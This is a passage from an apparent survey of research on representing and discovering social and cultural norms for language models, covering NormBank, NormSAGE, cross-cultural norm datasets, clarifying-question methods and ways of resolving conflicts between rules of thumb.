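The low score for human entries is more worrying than the scores for models, because the models learned from those entries. Ziems and colleagues attribute the low score to differences in what people know and believe. One annotator, probably familiar with the tradition, wrote that honouring your ancestors is normal for Cambodians at their New Year. Another person, unfamiliar with it, marked the behaviour as unexpected. The team had also asked for unusual cases, on which people are more likely to disagree.

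This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same judges found that 17.5% of the human situations contained constraints that could not all be true at once. Confusion between AND and OR might explain these contradictions, but differences in worldview do not. If the judges counted all of the contradictory situations as incorrect, they accepted two-thirds of the rest.

The payment scheme may also have lowered quality. Annotators earned a bonus of $0.18 for each additional constraint, and the instructions told them to try to come up with creative ones before answering that a behaviour was always or never expected. Judges thought 73% of the human constraints helped to express a norm, compared with 92% of davinci-003's. Some annotators may have added constraints that were true of the scene but made no difference to the norm.

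Judges are also likely to disagree about the boundary between "expected" and "okay." According to the qualification test, reading a book is not "expected" of an airline passenger, presumably because it is neither a duty nor very probable. A judge who thought it probable would reject the entry outright, even while agreeing that reading on a plane is fine.

Davinci-003 exceeded the 55%, but Ziems and colleagues suggest that its situations were more typical, which makes them easier to accept and less useful for learning exceptions. In one davinci-003 output, for example, a homeowner is expected to leave the backyard gate open. BART's output added that the homeowner is working outside, which at least gives a reason for leaving it open.

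RoBERTa matched the annotators' labels 75% of the time, more often than other people endorsed the entries. The two tasks differ, but RoBERTa's score, like Delphi's, measures only agreement with annotators. A team should have several people check particular entries before relying on them.

### Gains on other tasks

Ziems and colleagues also tested whether training on NormBank helps with other tasks. They trained RoBERTa on it, then on each new task, and compared the resulting model with one trained on the new task alone. Accuracy on moral dilemmas, where the model chooses between two actions, rose from 64.3% to 71.1%. On anecdotes, where it judges the conduct in a longer story, accuracy rose only from 68.3% to 68.7%.

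The improvement on dilemmas may have little to do with NormBank's structure. Training first on Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about people's motives and reactions, raised accuracy to 70.9%, almost the same as training first on NormBank. The small gain on anecdotes is disappointing for a resource about context, since anecdotes contain much more context than a choice between two short descriptions. However, the model also has to match each anecdote to the right constraints, and nothing in this training taught it to do that.

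### What the structure leaves out

The format's main drawback is that its three labels, like other categorical labels, leave out reasons and tone. NormBank gives the label "unexpected" both to a barista talking about sex in a café, which would embarrass the customers, and to growing tomatoes outside a greenhouse in freezing weather, which would kill the plants. In free text, the first would probably have been called "inappropriate" and the second "pointless".

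Some situations are also hard to capture in a list of constraints. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that the logic can be too hard for an annotator to work out, or the list too long to be practical. They worried that a long list might not fit into a language model's input, which is less of a problem now that models accept much longer texts. Personal relationships are a more lasting difficulty. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes behaviour towards strangers, which general conventions govern, from behaviour towards friends and family, which can be appropriate because of the history of a particular relationship. For example, whether you may tease a friend about his cooking depends on what has happened between you. An annotator could add that history as a constraint, but the entry would then apply to almost nobody else.

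The conditions can also make the annotators seem more widely informed than they were. The menu of countries had 195 entries, but every annotator was in the United States. Even the shrimp questions generalise too much, since many Hindus eat shrimp, as do many Jews who do not keep kosher.

The structure does make such problems easier to find. About 24% of the norms mention a country or a personal characteristic such as age, gender, religion or social class. A program can pick out every norm that depends on religion, which would be harder in a corpus of sentences because a sentence can concern a religion without naming it. Ziems and colleagues recommend letting the people affected by a norm review it.

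### Combining structure with sentences

Later projects often keep structured context but store the norm itself as a sentence. *Multi-Cultural Norm Base* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes conversations using ten factors, including the topic, the location, the speakers' ages and which of them has more power. ChatGPT then wrote norms for each combination. Even with this structured input, it often failed to use all the factors, so many norms were too general.

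Pham and colleagues also removed combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as two colleagues discussing school life at a restaurant, although any two colleagues with children might do this. A filter like this again assumes typical circumstances, which NormBank's designers were trying to avoid.

NormBank's entries are hard to convert into rules of thumb, so Pham and colleagues left it out of one experiment. In another, they tested Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on NormBank entries that specify a country. Its F1 was 10 without help, 24 when a program retrieved similar NormBank entries for it, and 45 after fine-tuning on NormBank. Random guessing among three labels would usually score higher than 10, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the labels mean. Retrieval worked best with a single entry, possibly because NormBank includes contrasting cases, and the entry most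 similar to a new case can easily have the opposite label.

*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) records whether a norm applies between people or between a person and an AI system, a type of context that SCENE lacks. A rule about table manners does not apply to a chatbot's behaviour, but a Canadian norm against asking about someone's wealth uninvited could. The paper also records whether law or informal social pressure enforces a norm, which restores a little of the missing reason.

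Classifying context remains difficult even for specialists. Cheng and colleagues label a Chilean norm "general", meaning that it holds in any situation, although it allows people to arrive slightly late to social gatherings but not to business meetings. Their scheme still helps select which norms to check in a chatbot's replies. In a demonstration with three models from 2025 or earlier, violation rates ranged from 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 23% for Gemini 2 Flash. A language model judged the violations, and the researchers say that human experts still need to validate its judgments.

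A robot's role is a natural way to organise its norms. *RobotEQ* (2026) uses one document for each role, such as teaching assistant, with nine parts on matters like physical contact, privacy and timing. A language model drafted each document and experts revised it. The prompt for the robot's model includes the document for its role. These documents keep the reasons and tone that NormBank loses, but the model has to infer how the guidelines combine.

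### Showing the context

Another approach is to show the scene instead of describing it. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023) uses images to test judgments of this kind. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses short videos filmed from a participant's point of view. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the model has to choose the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it. The researchers generated the wrong answers by changing details of the scene, so a wrong answer could be right for a slightly different video.

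People chose both the right action and the right justification 92% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model tested, did so 54% of the time. The human score is not comparable with NormBank's 55%. Rezaei and colleagues had two people validate every question and resolved their disagreements, so the benchmark favours cases with a clear answer.

GPT-4o scored 40% with the video, 21% with a written description of it and 18% with neither. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that language is fundamentally limited in capturing details such as distance and facial expression. The experiment supports only a weaker claim, because the descriptions came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fairly weak model, and may have missed important details. A person who knew which details to look for might have written better ones.

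### Noticing the context and following it

A correct set of conditions helps a system only if the system can detect when they hold. *NormAct* (2026) tested models that plan the actions of an agent in a physical environment. With no hint, they complied with the norm of staying out of private rooms 0.7% of the time, although they achieved their ordinary goal in 45% of cases. When the prompt stated the rule, compliance rose to 71%. For washing used dishes, it rose from 0% to 43%. The models could often follow these norms, so their main difficulty was probably recognising that the norms applied to the scene. But for waiting in a queue, stating the specific rule led to slightly lower compliance than giving a general hint or no hint.

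A model that behaves well may be following custom rather than the context it was given. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, tests for this by reversing the household rules in 11 episodes. A model that succeeds under both versions must be using the rules, because custom can't support both.

However, a model can respond to context without responding correctly. In the experiments for *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), adding details about consequences, emotions or relationships made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose an action that broke a rule. A model that became more lenient whenever it received more detail would do well on examples like the doctor and the roller coaster but would get the waiter wrong. A good test therefore needs details that make behaviour less acceptable as well as details that excuse it.

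Breadth and control are hard to achieve in the same test. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) has 9,000 questions but only nine categories of norms and norm conflicts, so that the effects of each can be compared systematically. NormBank covers far more behaviours but has far fewer variations on each.

A system may also be able to infer a norm from the context when it needs one, instead of looking one up. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches. With norms written for the particular question, the share of a small model's answers that reflected a relevant norm rose from 52% to 77%. With the most similar norms from a stored collection, the share was 49% to 51%. The collection was small and may often have lacked a suitable norm, so a larger one might have done better. On a second set of questions, retrieved norms reduced the share from 81% to between 45% and 50%, which suggests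 that a norm from the wrong context can be worse than none.

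## Finding the norms of other cultures automatically

A system can only look up norms that somebody has written down, and the main corpora record almost entirely the views of people living in the United States. This is true even of NormBank, which has a menu of countries. A chatbot that relied on these corpora would have a rule about running a blender at 5am, but perhaps none about whether a dinner guest in Seoul should refuse a second helping.

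One remedy is to pay people in each country to write rules. Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in a pilot for *VideoNorms*, asking annotators to write norms for short clips from television shows. Each clip involved many possible norms, which left a lot of room for disagreement, and the task was slow, expensive and tiring. Many researchers have therefore turned to norm discovery, the automatic extraction of norms from existing conversations or other text. People only check the results, if they are involved at all.

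### NormSAGE, step by step

Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022), in *NORMSAGE*, extracted norms from English and Chinese conversations using GPT-3. Everyday talk is private and hard to obtain in bulk. Besides a large collection of Chinese text messages, phone calls and online videos, they therefore used television comedies and dramas, some of which involve two cultures. *Fresh off the Boat*, for example, is about a Taiwanese family in America. They divided the transcripts into chunks of five lines and processed each chunk in four steps:

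1. **Discovery.** GPT-3 receives the five lines, with background such as the speakers' culture where it is available, and lists candidate norms.
2. **Correctness.** The program asks GPT-3 whether each candidate is a correct or acceptable social norm, and why. The score is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), where P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. The program drops candidates that score below 0.7.
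3. **Grounding in the conversation.** GPT-3 decides whether the conversation entails the norm, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. The score is the probability of the first two answers divided by the probability of all three, and the threshold is 0.6. Contradiction counts in a norm's favour because people often reveal a norm by breaking it.
4. **Removing duplicates.** The program compares numerical representations of the sentences and drops a norm if its similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.95, where 1 means identical.

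The full system produced more than 20,500 distinct norms, of which 1,250 (about 6%) are specific to a culture. In a test on 100 English conversations, judges picked the best norm for each conversation, with ties allowed. They chose the full system's norms 70% of the time, those from GPT-3 without the checks or extra structure 26%, and rules retrieved from Social Chemistry 101 6%.

To test the culture-specific norms, Fung and colleagues took ten pairs of contradictory norms for each of several comparisons, such as American and Taiwanese. They hid the names of the cultures and asked people familiar with both which norm belonged to which culture. People were right 80% of the time on average, ranging from 73% for African American and white American norms to 91% for Western and Muslim ones. Guessing would give 50%, so people would average 80% if they recognised 60% of the pairs and guessed the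 rest.

However, matching a norm to its culture doesn't confirm that the norm is accurate. In one contrasting pair from the paper, a Pakistani bride and groom may not meet until their wedding day, whereas British couples normally meet before. Anyone who knows the stereotype can match these to the right cultures, however many Pakistani couples actually meet beforehand. An exaggerated norm might even be easier to match than an accurate one.

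### From five lines of conversation to a norm

Suppose Emily, who has just moved from Ohio to Cologne, tells her flatmate Jonas that she will drill the holes for her shelves after lunch on Sunday. Jonas asks if it can wait until Monday. Emily points out that everyone will be awake by the time she starts. Jonas replies that it's still Sunday, and that Mrs Weber downstairs will be at the door within five minutes. Emily agrees to do it on Monday evening.

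A system like NormSAGE might produce these candidates (the conversation and the scores are invented):

| Candidate | Correctness | Grounding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Germany, it is rude to make noise on Sundays | 0.90 | 0.80 | Kept |
| In Germany, it is rude to be noisy on a Sunday | 0.90 | 0.80 | Dropped as a duplicate |
| It is good to be considerate towards your neighbours | 0.98 | 0.85 | Kept |
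| In Germany, it is important to be punctual | 0.95 | 0.20 | Dropped as irrelevant |
| In Germany, you should ask your neighbours before putting up shelves | 0.35 | 0.75 | Dropped as incorrect |

The first score of 0.90 could come from probabilities of 0.72 for "yes" and 0.08 for "no", since 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. The punctuality norm shows why the grounding step is necessary. The model would probably accept the norm as correct because it is a common belief about Germany, but it comes from the model's training, not from the conversation.

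The first norm passes every automatic check but is too broad. A German reader would point out that talking, or running a blender for a minute at noon, is fine on a Sunday, whereas drilling is not, even if nobody is asleep. They might change the norm to "In Germany, it is inconsiderate to drill on a Sunday, even in the middle of the day." NormSAGE has no step for this kind of correction. The norm about neighbours is true but not specific to Germany, and most of NormSAGE's output is likewise not specific to any one culture.

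### Norm categories and norm concepts

*NORMMARK* (Moghimifar, Qu and colleagues, 2023) uses "norm discovery" in a narrower sense. Its model labels each segment of a Mandarin conversation with one of seven categories, such as apology, criticism or request, or with "none". It can find where people apologise, but it does not produce rules for how they should do so.

NormMark is a Markov model, which means that each step depends on the one before:

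p(sᵢ, zᵢ, cᵢ | zᵢ₋₁, cᵢ₋₁) = p(sᵢ | cᵢ, zᵢ) · p(zᵢ | zᵢ₋₁) · p(cᵢ | cᵢ₋₁)

Here sᵢ is the text of segment i, cᵢ is its norm category, and zᵢ represents everything else that shapes the text, such as its topic. The last factor captures the order in which categories tend to occur. For example, requests often follow other requests and criticism. The model is weakly supervised, meaning it needs labels for only some of its training data. It learns from the unlabelled segments by predicting their wording.

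NormMark had an F1 of 44.2 out of 100 on a collection of 13,074 segments. Without the links between segments it scored 39.5, and GPT-3, which received the list of categories in its prompt, scored 33.6. When NormMark had only 50 labelled sequences to learn from, it scored 30.7, below GPT-3. All the figures come from single runs, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. A more basic limitation is that a model with a fixed list of categories cannot find a kind of norm outside that list.

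Pujari and Goldwasser (2024), in *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, used a model to propose norms freely and people to organise them. GPT-3.5 generated some 110,000 descriptions of norms and violations from about 23,000 Chinese conversations, most of them from television. A program grouped similar descriptions. Experts from the culture then picked out five to ten that belonged together and defined a "norm concept" from them. For "respect for authority", they recorded the settings where it applies, who should show respect, who should receive it, and what a violation looks like. The program assigned further descriptions to each concept, the experts marked good and bad matches, and the process was repeated with the remaining descriptions. The 35 resulting concepts covered 64% of the norm descriptions.

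The researchers also tested two ways of filtering out errors. In one, a model reconsidered its own judgments. In the other, several copies of GPT-4o-mini drew up criteria and applied them. Three native annotators checked a sample of 726 descriptions, with these results:

| Share judged correct | No filter | Model reconsiders | Several copies check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description is relevant to the conversation | 81.0% | 82.2% | 88.4% |
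| The description fits its concept | 91.0% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| The label for whether someone broke the norm | 60.3% | 64.3% | 66.1% |

Reconsidering barely improved relevance and discarded 27% of the good descriptions, compared with 9% for the group of checkers. Even after the better filter, a third of the violation labels were wrong. The annotators judged whether a description was relevant to a conversation, which is easier to establish than whether most Chinese people would accept the norm.

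Adding the cultural information helped models recognise emotions in the conversations. For one dataset, the F1 of a Llama model rose from 24.7 to 29.8. But Pujari and Goldwasser added facts about the setting and the speakers' relationships at the same time, so the norms may not account for all of the improvement.

### Comparing Chinese and American norms

Two lists of norms are hard to compare if they concern different situations. In *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment* (2023), CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues therefore matched the situations first. They translated those in Social Chemistry 101 and searched for similar questions on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. This gave 3,069 matched situations. In a manual check of 100, about 80% were correctly matched. GPT-3 then extracted rules of thumb from the most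 upvoted answer to each question, picked the Chinese rule most relevant to the American one, and classified the two as agreeing, conflicting or unrelated.

Three annotators who had each lived in both cultures for at least ten years corrected the results, changing GPT-3's decision in 38% of cases. In the final dataset, 35% of the pairs agree, 14% conflict and 51% are unrelated, so conflicts make up 29% of the related pairs. In one conflict, a pupil tells the teacher that a classmate cheated. The American rule is that it's wrong to be a tattle-tale, and the Chinese rule is that it's not wrong to report a cheating student.

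This conflict may not be a difference between the countries. Many Americans would report the cheat, and Social Chemistry 101 contains opposing American rules about many situations. The annotators tried to exclude such cases, but CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know every norm in a culture. They also define conflict broadly. In an example they gave GPT-3, the American rule is that you should attend your friend's wedding, and the Chinese rule is that your friend will understand if you can't. They call this a contradiction, although many people would accept both rules.

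Conflicts were slightly more common in situations about separation and family discord. The researchers connect this with the importance Chinese culture places on distinguishing outsiders from one's own people. But the correlations are at most 0.07, so each topic accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation. The two groups also differ in more than nationality, since over 80% of Zhihu's users have a degree.

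In *NormDial*, Li, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite direction, from norms to conversations. They started with expert descriptions of Chinese norms and had ChatGPT write more, then American counterparts. Native speakers corrected or removed bad ones, leaving 133 Chinese and 134 American norms. ChatGPT turned these into 4,231 dialogues in which people follow or break a norm. Because the American norms are counterparts of the Chinese ones, the dataset can cover how Americans respond to a compliment, but it would miss an American norm on a subject outside the Chinese list.

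Such dialogues can be used to test whether a model can spot a violation. ChatGPT found 86% of the violations in the Chinese dialogues and 99% in the English ones, but only about half of the turns it labelled as violations were correctly labelled. Many of the others only led up to a violation. A discovery system that made this mistake could infer a norm against harmless behaviour that came just before something rude.

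### Online communities, films and group chats

Other projects look for places where people comment on or enforce norms. *CultureBank* (2024) collects descriptions of cultural behaviour from TikTok and Reddit comments. Its pipeline extracted 11,000 descriptions from a random sample of 528,000 culture-related Reddit comments. These descriptions cover 2,000 cultural groups, a much finer division than by country.

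A single forum can also have its own norms. *ValueScope* (2024) compares Reddit communities on six dimensions, including politeness, sarcasm and verbosity, which experts on those communities helped choose. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) starts from moderators' decisions, because a community's posted rules rarely include all the criteria its moderators use. Its model scores individual words and phrases, so someone still has to infer the norms from them.

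In films, characters often reveal a norm by saying that they are proud or that someone should be ashamed. Rai, Zaveri and colleagues collected over 10,000 such expressions from about 5,400 Hollywood and Bollywood films for *Social Norms in Cinema* (2024). Hollywood characters mostly talk about their own shame, whereas Bollywood characters direct shame at others. Women face more disapproval than men in both. These findings describe what films show, and film-makers may prefer dramatic violations to ordinary manners.

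*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) studies norms at the scale of a single group chat. For instance, a group of friends might respond to bad news with practical advice and never with sympathy. A model reads a chat in which two or three messages demonstrate the norm without stating it, then writes the next message. Many of the norms go against ordinary politeness, so a model can't pass by relying on how people usually behave.

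Across eight models, the average success rate was 33%. It rose to 46% when the prompt mentioned that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm. Most of the gain came from two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro (from 37% to 84%) and Claude Fable 5 (from 47% to 82%), while GPT-5.5's score hardly changed. The initial scores were low partly because the researchers removed scenarios in which another Gemini model followed the norm without having seen it demonstrated. The test also had only 38 scenarios, and the model that judged the replies was stricter than a human auditor. The higher scores are the relevant ones for norm discovery, where the model is asked for norms outright. They suggest that some models can now infer an unfamiliar norm from a conversation.

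### How discovery goes wrong

A model may attribute a stereotypical norm to a culture because of what it has read elsewhere. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) had people from China, India, Iran and the United States write rules of thumb for the plots of films from their country, and had GPT-4o do the same. Other people from each country found GPT-4o's rules less stereotypical than the human ones. But the model did show stereotypes when asked to rate rules as a member of a culture. For example, Chinese annotators moderately agreed that it is bad to work all the time, whereas the model, answering as a Chinese person, most often disagreed.

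A team can test for this by keeping the conversation the same and changing the country named in the prompt. If the norms change with the name, they come from the model. Simply deleting stereotypical norms is a poor solution because Liu and colleagues found that rules specific to a culture were more likely to seem stereotypical (a correlation of 0.46). Indian annotators, for example, agreed that it is commendable to marry within your own religion but also considered the rule highly stereotypical.

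Norms can be stated too broadly, which is easy to miss because broad norms score well on accuracy. In the same study, people rated GPT-4o's rules about as accurate as human ones, except for China, where the human rules were rated slightly better. But they rated the model's rules as less specific to the culture. Judging accuracy alone would therefore reward a system for repeating that it is good to be considerate. Judges need to rate specificity separately or look for a case that the norm covers wrongly, such as running a blender at noon on a Sunday in Germany.

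Most of these projects treat a country as one culture because countries are easy to identify. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that NormSAGE does not distinguish Cantonese culture from Chinese culture in general. Disagreement among people from the same country is a sign of this problem, but a majority vote hides that disagreement. Another complication is that most of Liu and colleagues' annotators from China, India and Iran were living in English-speaking countries.

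People seldom discuss norms that everyone takes for granted, so a system that extracts norms from online text can miss them. CH-Wang and colleagues expect uncontroversial situations to be rare or absent on Zhihu, where censorship may also remove some opinions. Comments about cultural differences have a similar gap, since they mention what struck somebody as unusual. A team can detect the missing norms only by comparing the system's output with another source, such as a list that members of the culture wrote independently.

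If a model generates a false norm because it learned it as true, it will probably also mark the norm correct when checking it. Fung and colleagues compared GPT-3's correctness check with one by T0pp, a different and much smaller model, on 100 norms that people had labelled. The two were almost equally accurate (81% and 82%), but T0pp scored a correct norm above an incorrect one 92% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-3. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 tended to accept its own wording. Using a different model helps, although two models trained on similar text may have learned the same stereotypes.

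### What members of the culture add

People who know a culture can correct norms that sound plausible to outsiders. For the main VideoNorms dataset, Gemini 2.0 Pro proposed norms for clips from American and Chinese shows and gave evidence from the dialogue and gestures. At least three trained annotators from the relevant culture reviewed each one. They changed 18% to 26% of the fields for the American shows and 42% to 53% for the Chinese ones.

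These figures overstate how often the norm itself was wrong, since the fields also include details such as timestamps. All three Chinese annotators agreed on 14% of the items, compared with 54% for the Americans, so some of the Chinese annotators' changes may reflect differences of opinion. Even so, a team that had tested its system only on American shows would have greatly underestimated how much correction its output for Chinese shows needed.

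Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026), in *NORMVIZ*, applied this kind of validation to images covering 16 countries. They took norms from existing text collections and made pairs of images that differ in one culturally important detail. In a Japanese example, a guest gives a plate decorated with either four fish or three. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". They designed the pipeline to pair each significant or offensive image with a neutral one, but annotators from each country could label the images as they saw fit.

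About 39% of the 8,456 candidate pairs passed, leaving 3,272. Some failed because of a poor image rather than a wrong norm. But in 15% of the surviving pairs, the annotators labelled one image as appropriate and the other as offensive, so at least one image had a different meaning from the one the pipeline had assigned it. Without the annotators' labels, the benchmark would have scored correct answers as wrong.

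The best of the 21 models tested, Gemini 3.0 Flash, classified both images correctly in 25% of the pairs, compared with 11% for random guessing. GPT-5.2 reached 45% when a written description replaced each image, so difficulty seeing the detail was only part of the problem.

Unchecked norms can still be useful for training. Yerukola and colleagues also generated 64,000 training images from norms that an earlier project had extracted from web pages, without human validation. Fine-tuning on them raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, from 15% to 28%, although its score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points. A team with only a few reviewers should probably have them check the test data first, because errors there would hide problems like the drop for Argentina.

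Reviewers can correct only the norms they see. Varimalla and colleagues say their method aims for correct norms, not complete coverage, and the same is true of any project where a model suggests the norms first. Before showing reviewers the model's list, a team could ask each of them to write down a few norms that a newcomer would likely break. Any that the model missed would give a rough idea of how much else is missing.

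## Deciding which rule applies and settling conflicts

Applying rules of thumb to a new case involves two tasks. A system has to find the relevant rules and, if they give different verdicts, decide what to do (adjudication). The situation "punching a friend who stole from me" in Social Chemistry 101 shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Recall its four rules:

1. It is unacceptable to injure a person.
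2. People should not steal from others.
3. It is bad to betray a friend.
4. It is OK to want to take revenge.

All four rules are relevant, but only rule 1 applies to the punch. Rules 2 and 3 count against the friend, because Forbes and colleagues treat the theft as a betrayal. Under rule 4 the narrator may want revenge, but under rule 1 the narrator may not take it. The rules seem to conflict only if you add that a thief deserves what he gets, which is not in any of them.

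A program can also apply a rule to the wrong person. Punching a friend is arguably a betrayal too, so rule 3 could count against the narrator unless the program checks the label for who should follow the rule. The Reddit forum r/amitheasshole avoids some of this confusion by judging people instead of acts. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) lists the forum's verdicts, including "Everyone Sucks Here", which means both sides are to blame and would fit a thief and the friend who punched him.

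### Retrieving or generating the rules

Retrieval finds a similar stored situation and reuses its rules. In the punching example, the closest match might be a story about punching a friend over an insult, whose rules would cover the injury but not the theft. A model that generates rules can cover both. Generated rules were also more relevant in the Social Chemistry 101 experiments, but the retrieval method there was crude because it did not check whether a reused rule suited the new situation.

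A more capable system could retrieve norms and then have a model adapt them. Zhang and colleagues also tested this, giving retrieved examples to their larger, norm-writing model (without its special training) before it wrote norms for the smaller model. On one set of questions, the share of answers that reflected a relevant norm fell from 73% without retrieval to between 66% and 68%. On another, it rose slightly, from 68% to about 69%. Giving the stored norms directly to the smaller model had hurt results on this second set, and adapting them first avoided most of that harm. Having the larger model reason before writing its norms lowered the share on both sets.

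Generating rules has a drawback that relevance scores don't measure. A model could generate the rule "It is okay to punch a friend who steals from you", which is relevant but also decides the case. The model would then have settled the conflict while appearing only to look up a norm. With a retrieved rule, a team can check that somebody wrote it about a different case and see what labels it received. A sensible compromise is to generate rules but reject any that repeat the details of the situation, which the guidelines for human writers already forbid.

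### Asking a question first

Sometimes the description leaves out the fact that matters most. If the friend was holding a knife, the punch may have been self-defence. The verdicts on r/amitheasshole include "Not Enough Info" for posts that omit details needed to reach a judgment.

Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a model to ask for such details. They first collected questions from crowdworkers, five for each of 6,425 situations. The workers rarely agreed on what to ask, and in only 10% of situations did two of them write exactly the same question. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and adjusts to earn more. They calculated the reward for a question in four steps:

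1. One model invents two answers, one that supports the usual judgment of the action and one that weakens it.
2. Another model merges each answer with the original situation.
3. Delphi, the model that returns moral verdicts, gives the probability that each version is bad, okay or good.
4. The reward is the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, P and Q. M is their average, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of p log(p/m) over the three verdicts. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no overlap.

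Suppose the model generates the question "Why did you punch him?" and the invented answers are "He was coming at me with a knife" and "I wanted to hurt him". If Delphi's probabilities for bad, okay and good are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 with the first answer and 0.9, 0.1 and 0 with the second (all numbers here are made up), the divergence is 0.41. The question "When did you punch him?" might lead to "On Tuesday" and "On Friday", with probabilities of 0.80, 0.20 and 0 for Tuesday and 0.85, 0.15 and 0 for Friday. The divergence is then only 0.003, so training favours asking why.

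People tested each question by trying to think of one answer that would support their initial judgment and one that would weaken it. They managed both for 44% of the trained model's questions and 37% of those from a simpler model that always asked "why". The trained model's advantage is real but small, and for more than half of its questions, people could not think of an answer that would weaken their judgment.

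Delphi's own errors may also distort the choice of question. A rival method generated many questions and picked the one with the largest divergence. Its answers reversed Delphi's verdict 33% of the time, versus 25% for the trained model, but people could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions. Evidently, a question chosen to change Delphi's verdict won't always change a person's.

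Pyatkin and colleagues limit a conversation to three questions because the merged descriptions deteriorate after that. More fundamentally, questions can only supply missing facts. Two people may know exactly what the friend took and that nobody was in danger, and still disagree about whether the punch was justified. The person answering is also often the one whose conduct is in question, and may give an inaccurate account, such as describing a knife that wasn't there.

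### Facts that strengthen or weaken a rule

A team can also collect in advance the facts that would change a judgment. In *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) took about 10,000 rules from Social Chemistry 101 and had five workers extend each one with "especially if" and "unless". For example, the rule that you should help your family with funeral expenses is stronger if they have asked you to chip in and weaker if you can't afford it. This produced about 49,000 additions that strengthen a rule and 46,000 that weaken it. For rule 1, a worker might have written "especially if they can't fight back" and "unless they are attacking you".

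RoBERTa distinguished the two kinds of addition correctly 86% of the time, almost as often as people (88%). But it was still right 72% of the time when given only the addition and not the rule, compared with 52% for always choosing the more common answer, so some of its success came from telltale wording. Models were worse at writing good additions than at recognising them. Across this dataset and two others about general inferences, the best models wrote good additions at most 68% of the time.

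Three years later, *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much larger collection, with 578,000 contexts for 115,000 actions from Social Chemistry 101. Each context comes with a reason. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue, and less acceptable in a field of dry grass because the fire is likely to burn out of control. GPT-3 generated the first contexts, and a classifier trained on human ratings removed bad ones. The researchers then trained a smaller model on the rest, used it to generate more, and trained it again on the best of its own output.

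Human raters judged 86% of the contexts in a sample from the final dataset to be valid, but strict filtering raised that figure. When the final model generated a single context for each new action, without filtering, raters accepted 71%, compared with 56% for GPT-3. The researchers also report that their model beat GPT-4 by 86% to 77%, but they scored that comparison with the classifier that had selected the model's training data, which gave their model an advantage.

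"Strengthen" means different things in the two datasets. For Rudinger and colleagues, a fact strengthens a rule if it makes the rule's judgment more convincing, while for Rao and colleagues, a fact strengthens an action if it makes the action more acceptable. "The victim can't fight back" strengthens the rule against injuring people but makes injuring them less acceptable, so anyone combining the datasets needs to reverse the labels in one of them for every rule that condemns something.

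These collections record the direction of a fact's effect on a judgment better than its size. Most people might agree that the theft makes the punch more understandable, but many of them would still call the punch wrong. Rao and colleagues did ask raters whether a context shifted the judgment slightly or significantly, but even a significant shift need not reverse it.

### Three types of conflict and one more

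Suppose the narrator knows all the facts and the rules still disagree. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, distinguish three types of conflict. In each, two norms give inconsistent verdicts and there is some context in which both apply. The types differ in how the behaviours overlap. Since the four original rules don't strictly conflict, the examples below are invented rules that would conflict with "It is unacceptable to injure a person":

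| Type | How the behaviours overlap | Conflicting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | They are the same | It is okay to injure someone who has robbed you |
| Indirect | One includes the other | It is okay to punch a friend who stole from you |
| Intersecting | They overlap, but neither includes the other | It is okay to get back at someone who stole from you |

The last pair is intersecting because you can injure people without getting back at them, and you can get back at a thief without injuring him, for instance by never lending him anything again.

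This classification omits conflicts between different acts that nobody can do at the same time. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, gives the example of a shop assistant who must answer the phone immediately and must also serve the customers at the till. Neither duty forbids what the other requires, but when the phone rings during a sale, the assistant has to neglect one of them. Many everyday conflicts are like this, and a program cannot detect them just by comparing the wording of the rules, because it also has to know what is possible in the situation.

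### Which tie-breakers a sentence can support

Systems that resolve conflicts commonly use three tie-breakers borrowed from law. They prefer the more specific norm (*lex specialis*), the more recent one (*lex posterior*) or the one from the higher authority (*lex superior*). A rule of thumb has no date, rank or marked scope, which rules out most of these:

| Tie-breaker | Information it needs | What the sentence provides | Possible substitute |
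|---|---|---|---|
| More specific | Whether one rule's cases fall within the other's | Wording that a reader can compare | Structured conditions, as in NormBank |
| More recent | The order in which somebody adopted the rules | Nothing | Date of collection, a poor guide |
| Higher authority | Who issued each rule and how they rank | Nothing | Legality label, if law outranks custom |

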